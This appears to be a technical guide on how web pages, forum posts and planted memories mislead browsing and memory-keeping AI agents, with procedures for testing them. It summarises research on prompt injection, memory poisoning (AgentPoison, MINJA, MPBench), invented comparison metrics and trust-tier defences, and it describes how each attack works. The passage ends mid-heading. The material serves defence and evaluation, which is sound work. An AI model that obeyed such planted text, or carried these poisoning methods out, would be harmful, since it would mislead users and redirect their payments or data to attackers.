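A deep-research agent can read hundreds of pages in a few minutes and return a long report with citations. Nobody watches it read, and a false claim may appear among dozens of sound ones. Only about one web page in 124,000 contains a recognisable injection, but unreliable pages are far more common. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that 380 of 8,933 top-ranked search results, or 4.3%, came from content farms or similarly poor sites.

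If those pages were spread evenly, an agent that read ten results would find at least one about 36% of the time (1 − 0.957¹⁰), and an agent that read 28 would find one about 71% of the time. The pages probably cluster in certain subjects, so some tasks are much riskier than average. In one case cited by Dong and colleagues, a developer lost about $2,500 after using code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable page.

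To measure what agents do with such pages, the team wrote 300 test cases covering advertising, bias, harmful advice, injection and misinformation. Each case paired an innocent question with one unreliable page, which the software added to the real results of the agent's first search. The team ran the cases on 17 models between September and November 2025. GPT-4.1-mini gave the unsafe answer in 90.5% of trials when it was given search results for the user's question, 77.8% when it could decide when to search, and 57.4% in a deep-research program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a search tool had the lowest rate, 4.6%.

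The rates are high partly because the team kept only cases in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, had already failed. The figures are therefore useful for comparing agents but don't show how often agents fail in normal use. Labs have also released much stronger models since.

Searching more reduced failures. When GPT-4.1-mini chose how often to search, its failure rate stayed at about 74% even with a budget of nine searches, because it usually stopped early. The rate fell to 36.7% when the program forced it to make all nine. But the bad page appeared only in the first search's results, so every later search returned clean evidence. An attacker who planted text on several sites would reduce that benefit.

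A warning in the prompt that some websites might be unreliable made little difference. Screening the results beforehand with GPT-4.1-mini cut failures by roughly half, although it caught only 44.2% of the bad pages. The model could therefore identify many bad pages when it was only screening them, yet it relied on similar pages when answering a question.

Of the five risks, misinformation succeeded most often on average and injection least often. GPT-5 with a search tool never followed an injected instruction in these tests, but it still gave some other kinds of unsafe answers. Chen and colleagues likewise found that false evidence misleads recent models far more often than hidden commands do.

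Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in November 2026, in 3,520 research runs on an offline test system. Injected commands and pages optimised for AI search had almost no effect. In the attack that worked, the attacker invented a measure for comparing products, and the agent adopted it. In the hotel example, this could be a made-up "quiet nights score" on which only one hotel has a result. The attacker's product became the top recommendation in 16% to 28% of reports. Software that looks for injected instructions did not stop this attack, because it contained none. Prompting the agent to verify claims reduced the success rate but made the reports less useful.

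Attackers can get an invented product into an agent's report without having their own website. Zhang and colleagues did this by adding about 13 words to a single forum or video page. The product appeared in 22% to 37% of all reports, including those from runs in which the page never came up. When the agents received complete forum threads, with a longer addition to as many as three of them, the product appeared in 18% to 31% of reports, even though the added text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved. The added text also read more fluently than genuine posts, so a filter for odd writing would have removed genuine posts instead. After an early version of the study became public, moderators of a forum on medical supplements recognised that their forum was under this kind of attack and changed its rules.

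The team could not run the attack on commercial products without posting false claims on the real web, but they did count the products' citations. Pages written by users made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research. Gemini cited one video about cancelling a broadband contract in answers to 19 different questions. OpenAI's low figure is encouraging, but it covers only the pages the agent cited, and the agent may have read many more user-written pages.

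A company that relies on research reports can run a small version of these tests. It can use software to add a harmless false claim about an invented hotel to the search results before the agent receives them, then have a reviewer count how many reports repeat the claim. Some trials should use an invented criterion, and others should spread the claim over two or three pages, because testing only a planted command would probably make the agent look safer than it is.

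### Checking a browsing agent, step by step

The reviewer first runs a few dozen typical tasks and records every address that the browser or search tool requests, to find out which pages the agent opens unprompted. For each page, the reviewer notes whether the user named it, the agent picked it from search results, or a link led to it. To test links directly, the reviewer can build a page that links to a second page on a server they control, ask the agent to summarise the first, and check the server's log for a visit to the second. The agent may also read open tabs. Copilot in Edge read tabs from other sites without asking, so a page that the user opened an hour earlier could affect the current task. Pages that appear repeatedly and that the public can edit deserve the closest attention.

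Next, the reviewer checks whether frames and comments reach the model. Following Roesner and Kohlbrenner's method, the reviewer builds a test page and puts a different harmless fact in each place where a different person could write:

- the main text
- a frame from the same site
- a frame from another site
- a review
- a comment that appears only after a click
- a passage hidden from human readers

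The agent's answers to questions about the page show which facts it received. If it misses a fact, the reviewer should repeat the question at least three times in new chats, because agents don't behave the same way every time.

An agent's statement that it cannot see frames is weak evidence, so the reviewer should, where possible, inspect the text that the program sends to the model. If the program leaves out frames, the reviewer can remove advertisers who write only in frames from the writer set for that page. Those advertisers stay in the set if the model receives the frames, even if it doesn't mention them. Reviews and comments usually keep their writers in the set too, because they arrive as part of the page.

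The last check is which logged-in accounts the agent can use. The reviewer lists every account signed in on the agent's browser, then replaces each with a dummy account for testing. For each one, the reviewer records whether the agent can read private pages, fill in forms and submit them, and at which of these steps it asks the user. The test should include a made-up password typed into a password box, which both Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read. Accounts are most at risk when they stay signed in while the agent reads pages that strangers can write to.

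Many tasks don't need that overlap. The hotel assistant could compare hotels in a separate browser with no accounts signed in, and use the company card only on the payment page of the hotel it has chosen. Trail of Bits recommends this kind of separation but acknowledges that it removes much of the convenience that makes these browsers attractive. Separation protects the accounts but not the choice of hotel, because a seller could still steer the recommendation that the assistant carries from one browser to the other.

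## Checking an agent that keeps memories between sessions

Using a separate browser for research keeps strangers' web pages away from the company card. But if the assistant saves a note about what it read and reads the note while making a later payment, the strangers' text can still affect that payment.

### From a web page to a note

Most agent memory follows a cycle. At the start of a session, the software searches the stored memories for any that match the user's request and adds them to the context. The agent then does its work. During the session or after it, a model selects what seems worth keeping, often rewrites it as a short fact or summary, and stores it. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, write the two steps that involve memory as:

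cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Here xₜ is the user's request in session t, ρ is the search, and cₜ is what the search returns from the existing store, Mₜ₋₁. τₜ is the full record of the session, and U is the memory system's process for turning that record into an updated store. Because τₜ includes the pages and tool results that the agent read, any of them can end up in memory.

The model writes much of its stored memory itself. In *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026), a model keeping notes on 2,795 turns of conversation produced 967 memories. The model also reads old memories while writing new ones, so it can base one memory on another.

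Suppose that in March the hotel assistant reads a forum thread about Leeds, where a stranger claims that one hotel now takes company bookings only through a new payment site. The assistant saves a one-line note of the claim, and in April a moderator deletes the comment. In June the employee books Leeds again, and the search returns the note, which is in the assistant's own style and doesn't mention the forum. A reviewer who examined only the June session would find no hostile page. The note may also be more persuasive than the comment was, since Ye and colleagues found that models identify who is speaking largely by style.

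Rewriting can also change what a text means. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a supplier's PDF containing an attacker's payment instruction, supposedly valid until 30 June. An agent reviews the PDF on 30 May and stores the payment details without the end date. On 13 July it pays an invoice to the wrong account.

The writer set never shrinks unless memories expire, because it still includes the writers from earlier sessions. The chance that the store contains something hostile also grows. As an illustration, if each booking had a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a planted text, the chance that the store contained at least one after 250 bookings would be 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 22%.

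### How text gets into the store

| Route | Who can use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The user, and anyone whose text the user passes on | "Remember that I prefer quiet rooms" |
| Tool results | Whoever supplies the data a tool returns | A hotel's description in an availability search |
| Web pages, emails and files | Anyone who can write to them | The forum comment in March |
| The agent's own summaries | Anyone whose text was in the context | A note that condenses a long session |
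| Other agents or users with the same store | Everyone who can write to what they read | A colleague's assistant saves a false payment rule |

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, sort writes by what triggers them:

- an explicit instruction to remember something, which the agent carries out as given
- a standing rule in the system prompt, such as to save anything relevant
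- compaction, when the agent condenses its history because the context is full or the session is ending
- experience, when the agent saves the steps of a completed task as a procedure to reuse

Only the first needs text that looks like a command. Under a standing rule, a false statement can get into memory just by seeming useful. An attacker can repeat a claim in several places so that the model treats it as important during compaction. Saved procedures are probably the most dangerous, because the agent follows them step by step and some agents revise them after each use, treating any step that ran without error as sound.

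### "Summarize with AI" buttons

Companies have already tried to add instructions to the memory of other people's assistants. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported on "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites that open the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt includes a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

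The researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found over 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance and health. All came from real businesses, including one security vendor. Tools for making the buttons are freely available and promoted as a way to "build presence in AI memory". These tools probably explain why the prompts resembled each other.

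This is good evidence that companies were trying to change memories. It doesn't show how often they succeeded, because Microsoft gives no count of clicks or altered memories. In Microsoft's demonstration, a fictional website ended up in an assistant's list of saved memories, so the method worked on at least one product. But Microsoft says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that researchers could no longer reproduce several earlier results on Copilot.

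These prompts fall somewhere between user-supplied and retrieved text. When the user clicks, the prompt arrives as the user's own message, but someone else wrote it and the user may never read it. Neither a filter that inspects only web pages and tool results nor a rule that only the user may create memories would catch it.

A saved recommendation can also benefit people other than the company that planted it. Microsoft points out that many of these sites have comment sections, and an assistant that has learned to trust the site may also trust the comments.

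### AgentPoison and MINJA

Two earlier attacks established that a few bad records could control an agent, though both made assumptions that many products don't meet. (Their lead authors are not the Chen and Dong of the web studies.)

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assumed that the attacker could add records directly to the agent's memory or document collection and had full access to an embedding model. Their software searched for a short trigger phrase that would move any query containing it into a region of the embedding space that held only the planted records. Queries without the phrase still retrieved genuine records. In tests on agents for driving, question answering and health records, the agents retrieved the planted records 82% of the time and the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time, with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned. However, the trigger has to appear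 in the later request, and an outsider usually can't control what the user types.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that removes both requirements. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only ask the agent questions, but all users share one memory bank. For example, the attacker might want questions about patient A to return patient B's records. The attacker first asks a question that includes a false explanation of why A's data is now under B, and the agent stores the question with its own reasoning. The attacker then repeats the question, shortening the explanation each time, until the memory bank contains ordinary-looking questions about A, each followed by reasoning that looks up B. When another user asks about A, the agent retrieves these examples, copies their reasoning and looks up B instead.

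Across three kinds of agent running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced the intended record, and 76.8% of later test questions triggered the false reasoning. Giving each user a separate memory would stop the basic attack. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could take over someone's account, but that is much harder than asking questions.

### MPBench: six attacks on two agents

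In MPBench, a benchmark by Dash and colleagues, the attacker can only place text in something the agent reads during a normal task, such as a document, an email or a tool's output. The researchers didn't assume that the memory store is shared or that the attacker can access it directly. The benchmark has 3,240 cases covering six kinds of attack. After each task, a language model judged whether the attacker's message, or a paraphrase of it, was in memory. If it was, the researchers opened a new session, asked a related question and checked whether the agent acted on the planted memory.

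They tested two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the open model GPT-OSS-120B:

| What the planted text does | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: acted on later, if saved | Hermes: saved | Hermes: acted on later, if saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Sets a condition that the user's next reply will probably meet | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
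| Repeats a claim so that it survives compaction | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| States a false fact as ordinary information | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| Describes a past success that never happened | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Adds a bad step to a task the agent may save as a procedure | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% |

(OpenClaw did not save procedures in this way.)

Multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the results gives an end-to-end success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes. Both ran the same model, so the gap must come from the programs. Hermes has a looser rule about what to save, and condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters. It also copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so a stranger's claim can end up among the instructions with the highest priority. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent calls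 a search tool.

Filters built to detect prompt injection caught only some of the attacks. The best of four, PromptArmor, caught 84% of the attacks with recognisable patterns, such as commands or repetition, but only 43% of those that resembled ordinary facts or experience. Retraining or adapting three of the filters for memory attacks brought little improvement.

MPBench's email, Slack and web cases gave the agent the text in a labelled block instead of through a real tool call, and another model might behave differently. The results are therefore more useful for choosing memory settings than for predicting how often an attack will work.

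### Memories that lie dormant

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with false memories about the user. An attacker hides text in a document, and when the user asks about the document, the assistant stores a preference or habit that the user never expressed. The false memory can then go unused until a later conversation touches on the subject.

The researchers paired documents with false memories to make 700 cases. In 500, the memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or style of conversation. In the other 200 it concerned actions, such as where to send files. One language model wrote and revised a reusable attack text, guided by another model's comments on its failures. The team then tested retrieval and use separately, with 400 of the false memories and new sessions that no longer contained the document. The table gives the range across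 six models:

| Stage | Preferences and beliefs | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Saved, when the model has its own memory tool | 64.2–99.8% | 6.5–97.0% |
| Saved, when a separate program manages memory | 13.6–86.4% | 5.5–82.5% |
| Retrieved for a related request | 90–95% | 94–98% |
| Retrieved for an unrelated request | 3–8% | 13–18% |
| Used after retrieval, for a related request | 42–85% | 60–89% |

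For related requests, the whole chain succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases about preferences and 3.0% to 66.0% of cases about actions. For unrelated requests it succeeded in at most 5%. A false memory can therefore go unnoticed through months of other work and then affect the one task it concerns.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved the fewest false memories in every setting, but it still acted on 60% of the false action memories when a related request retrieved them. GPT-5.5 saved nearly all the false preferences in a set-up modelled on its own product and fewer in set-ups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's, so the result depends on the set-up as well as the model. The team also tested the live websites with attacks that had already worked. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22. These figures are weak evidence of how often a new attack would work, but they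 show that the weakness existed in real products. Labs have since released stronger models.

Yang and colleagues tracked one planted tool result across up to 60 sessions in five memory systems. With GPT-5.6-Luna and text refined for each system, the attack succeeded in at least one later session in 30% to 71% of runs whose tasks were all of one kind. In A-MEM, one of the five systems, it succeeded in 19% of the sessions where the agent first read the text and in 44% of all later tasks, so a test that ended with the first session would have missed most of the harm.

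The planted text also spread to new memory entries, because an agent that acted on a bad memory sometimes saved a record of what it had done. In 37% to 63% of the later sessions that retrieved the refined text, at least some of it came from entries written after the original. The effect weakened over time in four of the five systems, but in the fifth, Letta, it still reached about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later.

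### Do genuine memories crowd out false ones?

Most early experiments began with an empty or nearly empty memory, which may have made the attacks look stronger than they are in practice. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated MINJA with six genuine records already stored, two of them about the targeted patient. The attack's success rate fell from 62% to about 7% on GPT-4o-mini and from 53% to zero on a small Llama model. But they tested only one pair of patients, and their memory search compared spelling instead of meaning.

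In the original MINJA tests, the attack's success rate on one set of hospital records fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of harmless questions rose from 25 to 100. It stayed above 80% on another set and above 95% on a shopping site.

Yang and colleagues filled each memory with around 50 past conversations before planting anything. The attack then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks in any system, and none in Letta, which had previously been among the most vulnerable. But Memora had the highest rate, and 45% of its runs still had at least one affected task. Genuine memories probably help most when they are about the same subject as the false one. Similarly, attacks on company search work best on questions the company's own documents barely answer. An assistant is likely to have few genuine memories about a new supplier or a city where it has never made a booking.

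### Logging writes and showing them to users

The first check is whether the system logs every memory it creates or changes. Each log entry should give the stored text, the time, the session, what triggered the write, and every item in the model's context at that moment. The program that assembles the context can record this exactly. Asking the model where a memory came from can't replace the log, because Dash and colleagues list poor source attribution among the weaknesses behind these attacks. Ameur and colleagues added such tracking, along with encryption, to the open-source memory program mem0 in about 140 lines of code.

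The log should distinguish a prompt that arrived through a link from one the user typed. Microsoft also suggests searching company email and chat for links that open an assistant with words such as "remember" in the prompt. To test the log, the reviewer can pick 20 recent memories and try to trace each one back to a message, page or file. If a memory can be traced only to an earlier summary, the log is incomplete. Log entries need to be kept as long as the memories, partly because a check made when a memory is written can't account for future requests. The origin labels used in trust tiers depend on the same records.

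The reviewer should next check whether users can see what the assistant has stored. Most assistants have a settings page that lists saved memories and lets the user delete them. The reviewer should save a harmless memory by each route, including as a summary and as a saved procedure, and see whether it appears on that page. Each entry should show its date and source, because an employee can't judge "Hotel X takes payment through site Y" without knowing that it came from a forum. Few people will read hundreds of entries, so users would probably catch more bad ones if the assistant showed a short notice whenever it saved something from outside material.

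### Testing whether web text can create a memory

For this test, the reviewer builds three versions of a web page about an invented hotel, each containing the same harmless made-up fact with a unique code. The fact appears once in the first version, in several places in the second, and with an explicit request to remember it in the third. The agent should read each version during an ordinary task, and some of the sessions should be long enough to trigger compaction. The test is worth repeating with an email, a tool result and a link that fills in the prompt.

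After each session, the reviewer searches the store for the code and for paraphrases of the fact. The reviewer then makes a related request and an unrelated one in new sessions that don't include the page. This gives separate rates for saving, retrieval and use, which show where the agent needs a defence. The test should cover both a new account and one with months of genuine memories. If agents or employees share a store, it should also include a request from a second account.

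Finding no saved memories would be only mildly reassuring, because more refined text might still work. In the study by Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-5.5 saved 4.2% of the false preferences from a simple attack disguised as a user review, but 99.8% from the refined text. If any of the harmless versions does create a memory without the user's approval, text the agent reads can add to its memory, and the company doesn't need a hostile test to confirm it.

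### Rehearsing deletion

Deleting a bad memory often leaves copies of its content in summaries and other notes. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) therefore counts a deletion as correct only if everything the model derived from the deleted message is also deleted. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), many tools that let users delete a memory remove the visible entry but not the summaries or embeddings made from it.

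Ameur and colleagues planted secrets, such as a door code, in conversations and then deleted the messages that contained them. After ordinary deletion, someone with all the files and current keys could still recover 70 of the 71 secrets. Even when the researchers made each deleted message permanently unreadable, that person could recover 67, because the model had copied them into other memories. The researchers were studying privacy, but a false payment rule could survive deletion in the same way.

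Removing everything derived from a bad entry can also destroy good memories, but far fewer of them if the memories are short notes with few sources. Suppose someone deletes a random fraction p of the source texts, along with every memory the model wrote while any of them was in view. A memory written with f source texts in view survives with a probability of about (1 − p)ᶠ. If p is 1%, about 4% of notes based on four texts are lost, compared with about 73% of summaries based on 130. The measured losses were similar, at 3.8% of memories when the model took notes on four turns at a time and 73.0% when it summarised whole sessions.

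Asking an agent to clean its own memory is unreliable. MemSecBench tested this in 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model. On average, the agents removed or neutralised the bad content in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but they did so while keeping all the required good memory in only 56.1%. GPT-5.5 with the A-MEM memory system did both in 93% of cases when run in OpenClaw, but in 24% when run in Hermes.

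A company can rehearse deletion with the harmless code from the web test:

1. Save the made-up fact, then use the assistant for several sessions so that it retrieves the fact, writes summaries and perhaps saves a procedure. Take a backup.
2. Use the log to list every memory written while the fact, or anything derived from it, was in the context.
3. Withdraw all of these at once, so that the assistant can't use one while someone is repairing another.
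4. Delete the original and rebuild the useful summaries from the remaining sources.
5. Search the store, its indexes and its history tables for the code and for paraphrases, then make the related request again in a new session.
6. Check that a list of genuine memories, drawn up beforehand, is still there.
7. Restore the backup on a test system and see whether the deleted fact returns.

The withdrawal and rebuilding steps follow *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026). With complete records of what each memory came from, its method cut exposure to invalid memories to zero, from between 69.8% and 94.3%. If the log is incomplete, the safest alternative is to restore the whole memory from before the bad entry and lose everything saved since. Little would be lost if someone notices the forum comment in March, but by June the agent would lose three months of genuine memories.

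## Sorting sources into trust tiers

Trust tiers rank sources by how much their text is allowed to influence the agent. They can limit the harm from a bad memory before anyone notices it and can delete it.

Developers use trust tiers in three different ways. In June, for example, the hotel assistant recalls a note from a forum saying that a hotel now takes payment only through a new site. The program could instruct the model not to follow instructions in forum text. The memory search could rank the note below memories from better sources, so that it might never reach the model. Or ordinary software could block payments to any address that came only from a forum, even if the model tries to make them. A vendor that advertises trust tiers may mean any of these, and the buyer should ask which, because they fail for different reasons.

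### Telling the model whom to obey

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024. They ranked system messages above the user's messages, and the user's messages above anything a tool returned, then trained a model to follow the higher-ranked text when instructions conflicted. OpenAI has since added a developer role between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the current rule as a series of narrowing choices. B₀ is the set of all possible responses. Taking the roles from the highest down, Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role i:

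Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response is in both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

Suppose the developer's instructions cap rooms at £150 and the employee asks for a hotel in Leeds. The assistant can follow both instructions, so both count. If a web page then contains an instruction to book a £400 suite, the assistant can't follow it without breaking the cap, so it should ignore that instruction.

Giving strangers' text no authority is much safer than ranking it last. A ranking settles conflicts between sources but doesn't determine whether a source may give instructions at all. If a web page asks the assistant to list one hotel first, and no higher-ranked source conflicts with that request, an assistant following only the ranking should comply. By default, the Model Spec avoids this problem by treating instructions in tool outputs as information. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction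 Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and likewise gives retrieved data and tool outputs zero authority. Anthropic's hierarchy for Claude is related but explicitly not strict, according to *When Context Gets Root* (2026).

Training improves obedience to the hierarchy. Guo and colleagues built a set of simple tasks that a short program can grade, such as keeping a PIN secret. An attacking model wrote lower-ranked messages to make the model being trained fail, using the result of each attempt to write the next. After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score against human testers who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so roughly one attempt in eight still worked. The model also became slightly less useful in ordinary chat, where its win rate against an older OpenAI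 model fell from 71% to 66%.

The model can apply the hierarchy only if it can tell what rank each piece of text has. Role labels and spotlighting mark the text from outside the model. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) also lists segment embeddings, which add a signal for the privilege level to the numbers that represent each token. This removes the overlap Pant and colleagues described, at least at the input. But the model still has to act on the signal, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can internally give too much weight to a lower-ranked request. The agent program can also give text the wrong rank, as Hermes does when it copies memories into the system prompt.

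Four roles are too few for many agents, because the finance team's travel policy and a stranger's review may both reach the model as tool output. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026; not the Zhang of the forum study) gave each instruction its own privilege number and told the model which numbers take priority. Their 853 tasks had up to 12 levels and contained no disguised attacks, but the best models still passed fewer than half, and GPT-5.4 passed about 40%. The scoring was strict, because one wrongly resolved conflict failed the whole task, and labs have since released stronger models. But accuracy fell as the number of levels rose, and changing only the format of the labels lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8%. A developer would do better to show the model two or three clear ranks and leave finer distinctions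 to ordinary software.

### A tier table for the hotel assistant

Here is one way to sort the hotel assistant's sources, with 5 as the most trusted tier:

| Tier | Sources | May it give instructions? | What the assistant may do with the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The developer's standing instructions | Yes | Treat it as binding, even on the employee |
| 4 | What the employee types or confirms | Yes, within tier 5 | Act on it |
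| 3 | Records with a few known editors, such as the travel policy and the supplier register | Only limits that the employee asked it to respect | Use it to fill in a payment |
| 2 | Files that many staff can edit, and prices and dates from the availability service | No | Compare and calculate, but not decide who gets paid |
| 1 | Email, web pages, reviews, hotels' own descriptions, and anything with no record of its source | No | Quote it and name the source |

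A text's tier depends on who wrote it, if the system can identify the writer. A hotel's description stays in tier 1 even when it arrives through the availability service, and so do the paragraphs four hotels supplied for the conference invitation. A prompt filled in by a "Summarize with AI" button also belongs in tier 1, although it arrives as the employee's own message.

Text that mixes several sources takes the lowest tier among them. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, states this as a formal rule, which in symbols is:

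tier(x) = min tier(s), over all the sources s of x

If the assistant writes a summary from the travel policy (tier 3), a file on the shared drive (tier 2) and a forum thread (tier 1), the summary is in tier 1. The assistant may quote it to the employee but can't use it to fill in a payment.

The rule is safe but can be very restrictive. An agent's context usually keeps everything it has read, so after it opens one web page, a strict reading would put everything it writes in tier 1 for the rest of the task. In *Memlineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) estimated this effect with 13 scripted tasks in which trusted and untrusted text shared a context. Applying the rule to the whole context blocked all 13 actions. When the software instead checked the source of each sensitive detail, such as the recipient of a payment, it kept out all 13 of the attacker's values and still completed nine of the actions,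 partly by replacing the attacker's value with one from a trusted bill. The rule therefore works best on single values, provided that the software can trace each one to its source.

### How the published schemes differ

Researchers disagree about how many tiers there should be and what belongs at the bottom. Chinaei puts tool descriptions below even untrusted tool output, because whoever runs a tool's server can rewrite its description to influence the agent. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, turns each tier into a number for ranking memories. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, uses tiers to decide whether a memory may justify an action. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP-Phalanx*, have the browser colour-code the tools that web pages offer to agents. (This is a different Lee from the author of the site-isolation study.)

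| Scheme | Tiers, from most to least trusted | What the tier controls |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | System, developer, user, tool | Whom the model obeys |
| Zhang and colleagues | Any number, set while the agent runs | Whom the model obeys |
| Karunanidhi | System (1.0), privileged (0.85), internal (0.7), unknown (0.5), untrusted (0) | How high a memory ranks |
| Chinaei | System instructions, user input, trusted tool output, untrusted tool output, tool descriptions | Whether a tool call may run |
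| Ouyang and Hou | Trusted, derived from trusted, derived from untrusted, external | Whether a sensitive tool call may run |
| Louck | Trusted, agent, untrusted | Whether a memory may justify an action |
| Lee and colleagues | Green, yellow, red | Whether a page's tool runs directly, after a check, or not at all |

Karunanidhi's scheme places text with no known source closer to internal memories than to untrusted ones, whereas the hotel table places it at the bottom. An attacker who can remove a source label therefore gains a lot under Karunanidhi's scheme.

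### Using tiers to rank memories

Karunanidhi tested ranking on Aegis, an open-source memory program made by the author's own company. The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hidden in long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a language model wrote three false memories, which were short exchanges that gave a wrong answer in everyday language and reused the question's wording. If the user had 20 Spotify playlists, for example, the wrong answer was 15. The false memories contained no instructions, and nobody refined them against the search software. All 360 together made up about 1.2% of the memory store.

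The search returned 15 memories per question, and a model answered from those. Accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300, so the utility retained was 35%. All three false memories were among the results for every question, filling 20% of the places, and one of them always ranked first.

Aegis screens text before storing it, but it rejected none of the 360. Its screening is not especially weak, since with the language-model stage switched on it caught 83.2% of a set of indirect injections and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences containing suspicious-looking words. (The paper's abstract pairs the 83.2% with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, which belongs to the version without the language model.) But a sentence about playlists contains nothing suspicious for such a filter to detect, so the filter could reject it only if it already had the right answer.

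That leaves the ranking. Aegis adds up several scores for each memory. If two memories differ only in similarity and trust, the part that matters is:

score = wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust

Here wₛ and wₜ are the weights for similarity and trust. An internal memory has a trust value of 0.7 and an untrusted one has 0. A false, untrusted memory f therefore outranks a genuine, internal memory g when:

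wₛ × sim(f) > wₛ × sim(g) + wₜ × 0.7

Moving the similarities to one side and dividing by wₛ gives:

sim(f) − sim(g) > (wₜ × 0.7) / wₛ

The right-hand side is the margin, the lead in similarity that an untrusted memory needs to outrank a trusted one. Aegis's default weights were 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, so the margin was 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. The false memories were phrased like the questions, which gave them a lead of 0.32 over the genuine evidence, too large for the default weights to overcome. Accuracy with those weights was 0.317, statistically indistinguishable from accuracy with no defence.

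Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45. The margin became 0.35 × 0.7 / 0.45 = 0.544, well above the false memories' lead. Accuracy rose to 0.475, and a false memory ranked first for only 2% of questions. False memories still filled 8.8% of the places, probably because they could outrank weaker genuine memories further down the list.

The same calculation applies to a memory that has lost its source label. Aegis gives unknown sources a trust value of 0.5, only 0.2 below internal memories, so even at the higher weight the margin is 0.35 × 0.2 / 0.45, or about 0.156. The false memories' similarity lead would have easily exceeded that. An operator whose product uses a weighted sum can calculate its margins in a few minutes, then compare them with the similarity lead of marked documents that copy likely questions.

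### What the larger weight cost

In that experiment, every untrusted memory was false, so an untrusted label was enough to identify a memory as false. Karunanidhi therefore tried the higher weight on two other stores. Harmless untrusted text made up 18.7% of one store, which also contained the false memories. There, the higher weight raised accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700. This result overstates the benefit, because none of the harmless untrusted text contained an answer, so hiding it also removed clutter.

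The other store contained no false memories, but the true evidence carried the untrusted label. With trust weighting, accuracy fell from 0.858 to 0.042, and the search returned none of the evidence for any of the 120 questions. The model declined to answer in 96.2% of cases instead of making something up.

The 0.544 margin causes this collapse. Similarity can't exceed 1, so once 15 internal memories have a similarity above 0.456 (1 − 0.544), an untrusted memory can't reach the top 15 even if it matches the question perfectly. A long history mostly about one person's life will often contain that many moderately similar memories.

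The penalty also seems to have suppressed honest text more than it suppressed the attack. At the same weight, false memories still took 8.8% of the places in the original experiment, while genuine untrusted evidence took none. The attacker had copied the wording of the questions, which people don't do in ordinary messages. Attackers can also use the penalty to remove a useful source from the results by getting it labelled untrusted.

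Karunanidhi concludes that no trust weight would work well, because any weight large enough to stop a capable attacker would also shut out honest outside text. The experiment tested only two settings, with one embedding model and one memory program, so the conclusion rests more on the arithmetic than on a search for a better setting. A weight between the extremes might work in a system whose similarity scores spread more widely. But the attack was about as crude as such an attack can be, and stopping a better one would require a larger margin.

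### A cap on untrusted text

Karunanidhi proposes capping the share of retrieved text that may come from untrusted sources, instead of applying a penalty. For example, the search could reserve 12 of its 15 places for trusted memories and leave three for the best untrusted ones. An attacker could not get a fourth place however closely their text matched the query, and honest outside evidence could still get in. Nobody has built or tested this for Aegis.

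Judging by the experiment's figures, the size of the cap would probably matter a great deal. Without any defence, false memories cut accuracy to 0.300 by taking exactly three of the 15 places, so a cap of three would have let them all in. A cap of one would have kept out two, but the remaining place would probably have gone to a false memory whenever it matched the question better than the honest outside text did. A cap might work better if the search also labelled the outside memories for the model, or chose them from different writers, but both ideas need testing.

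### Laundering

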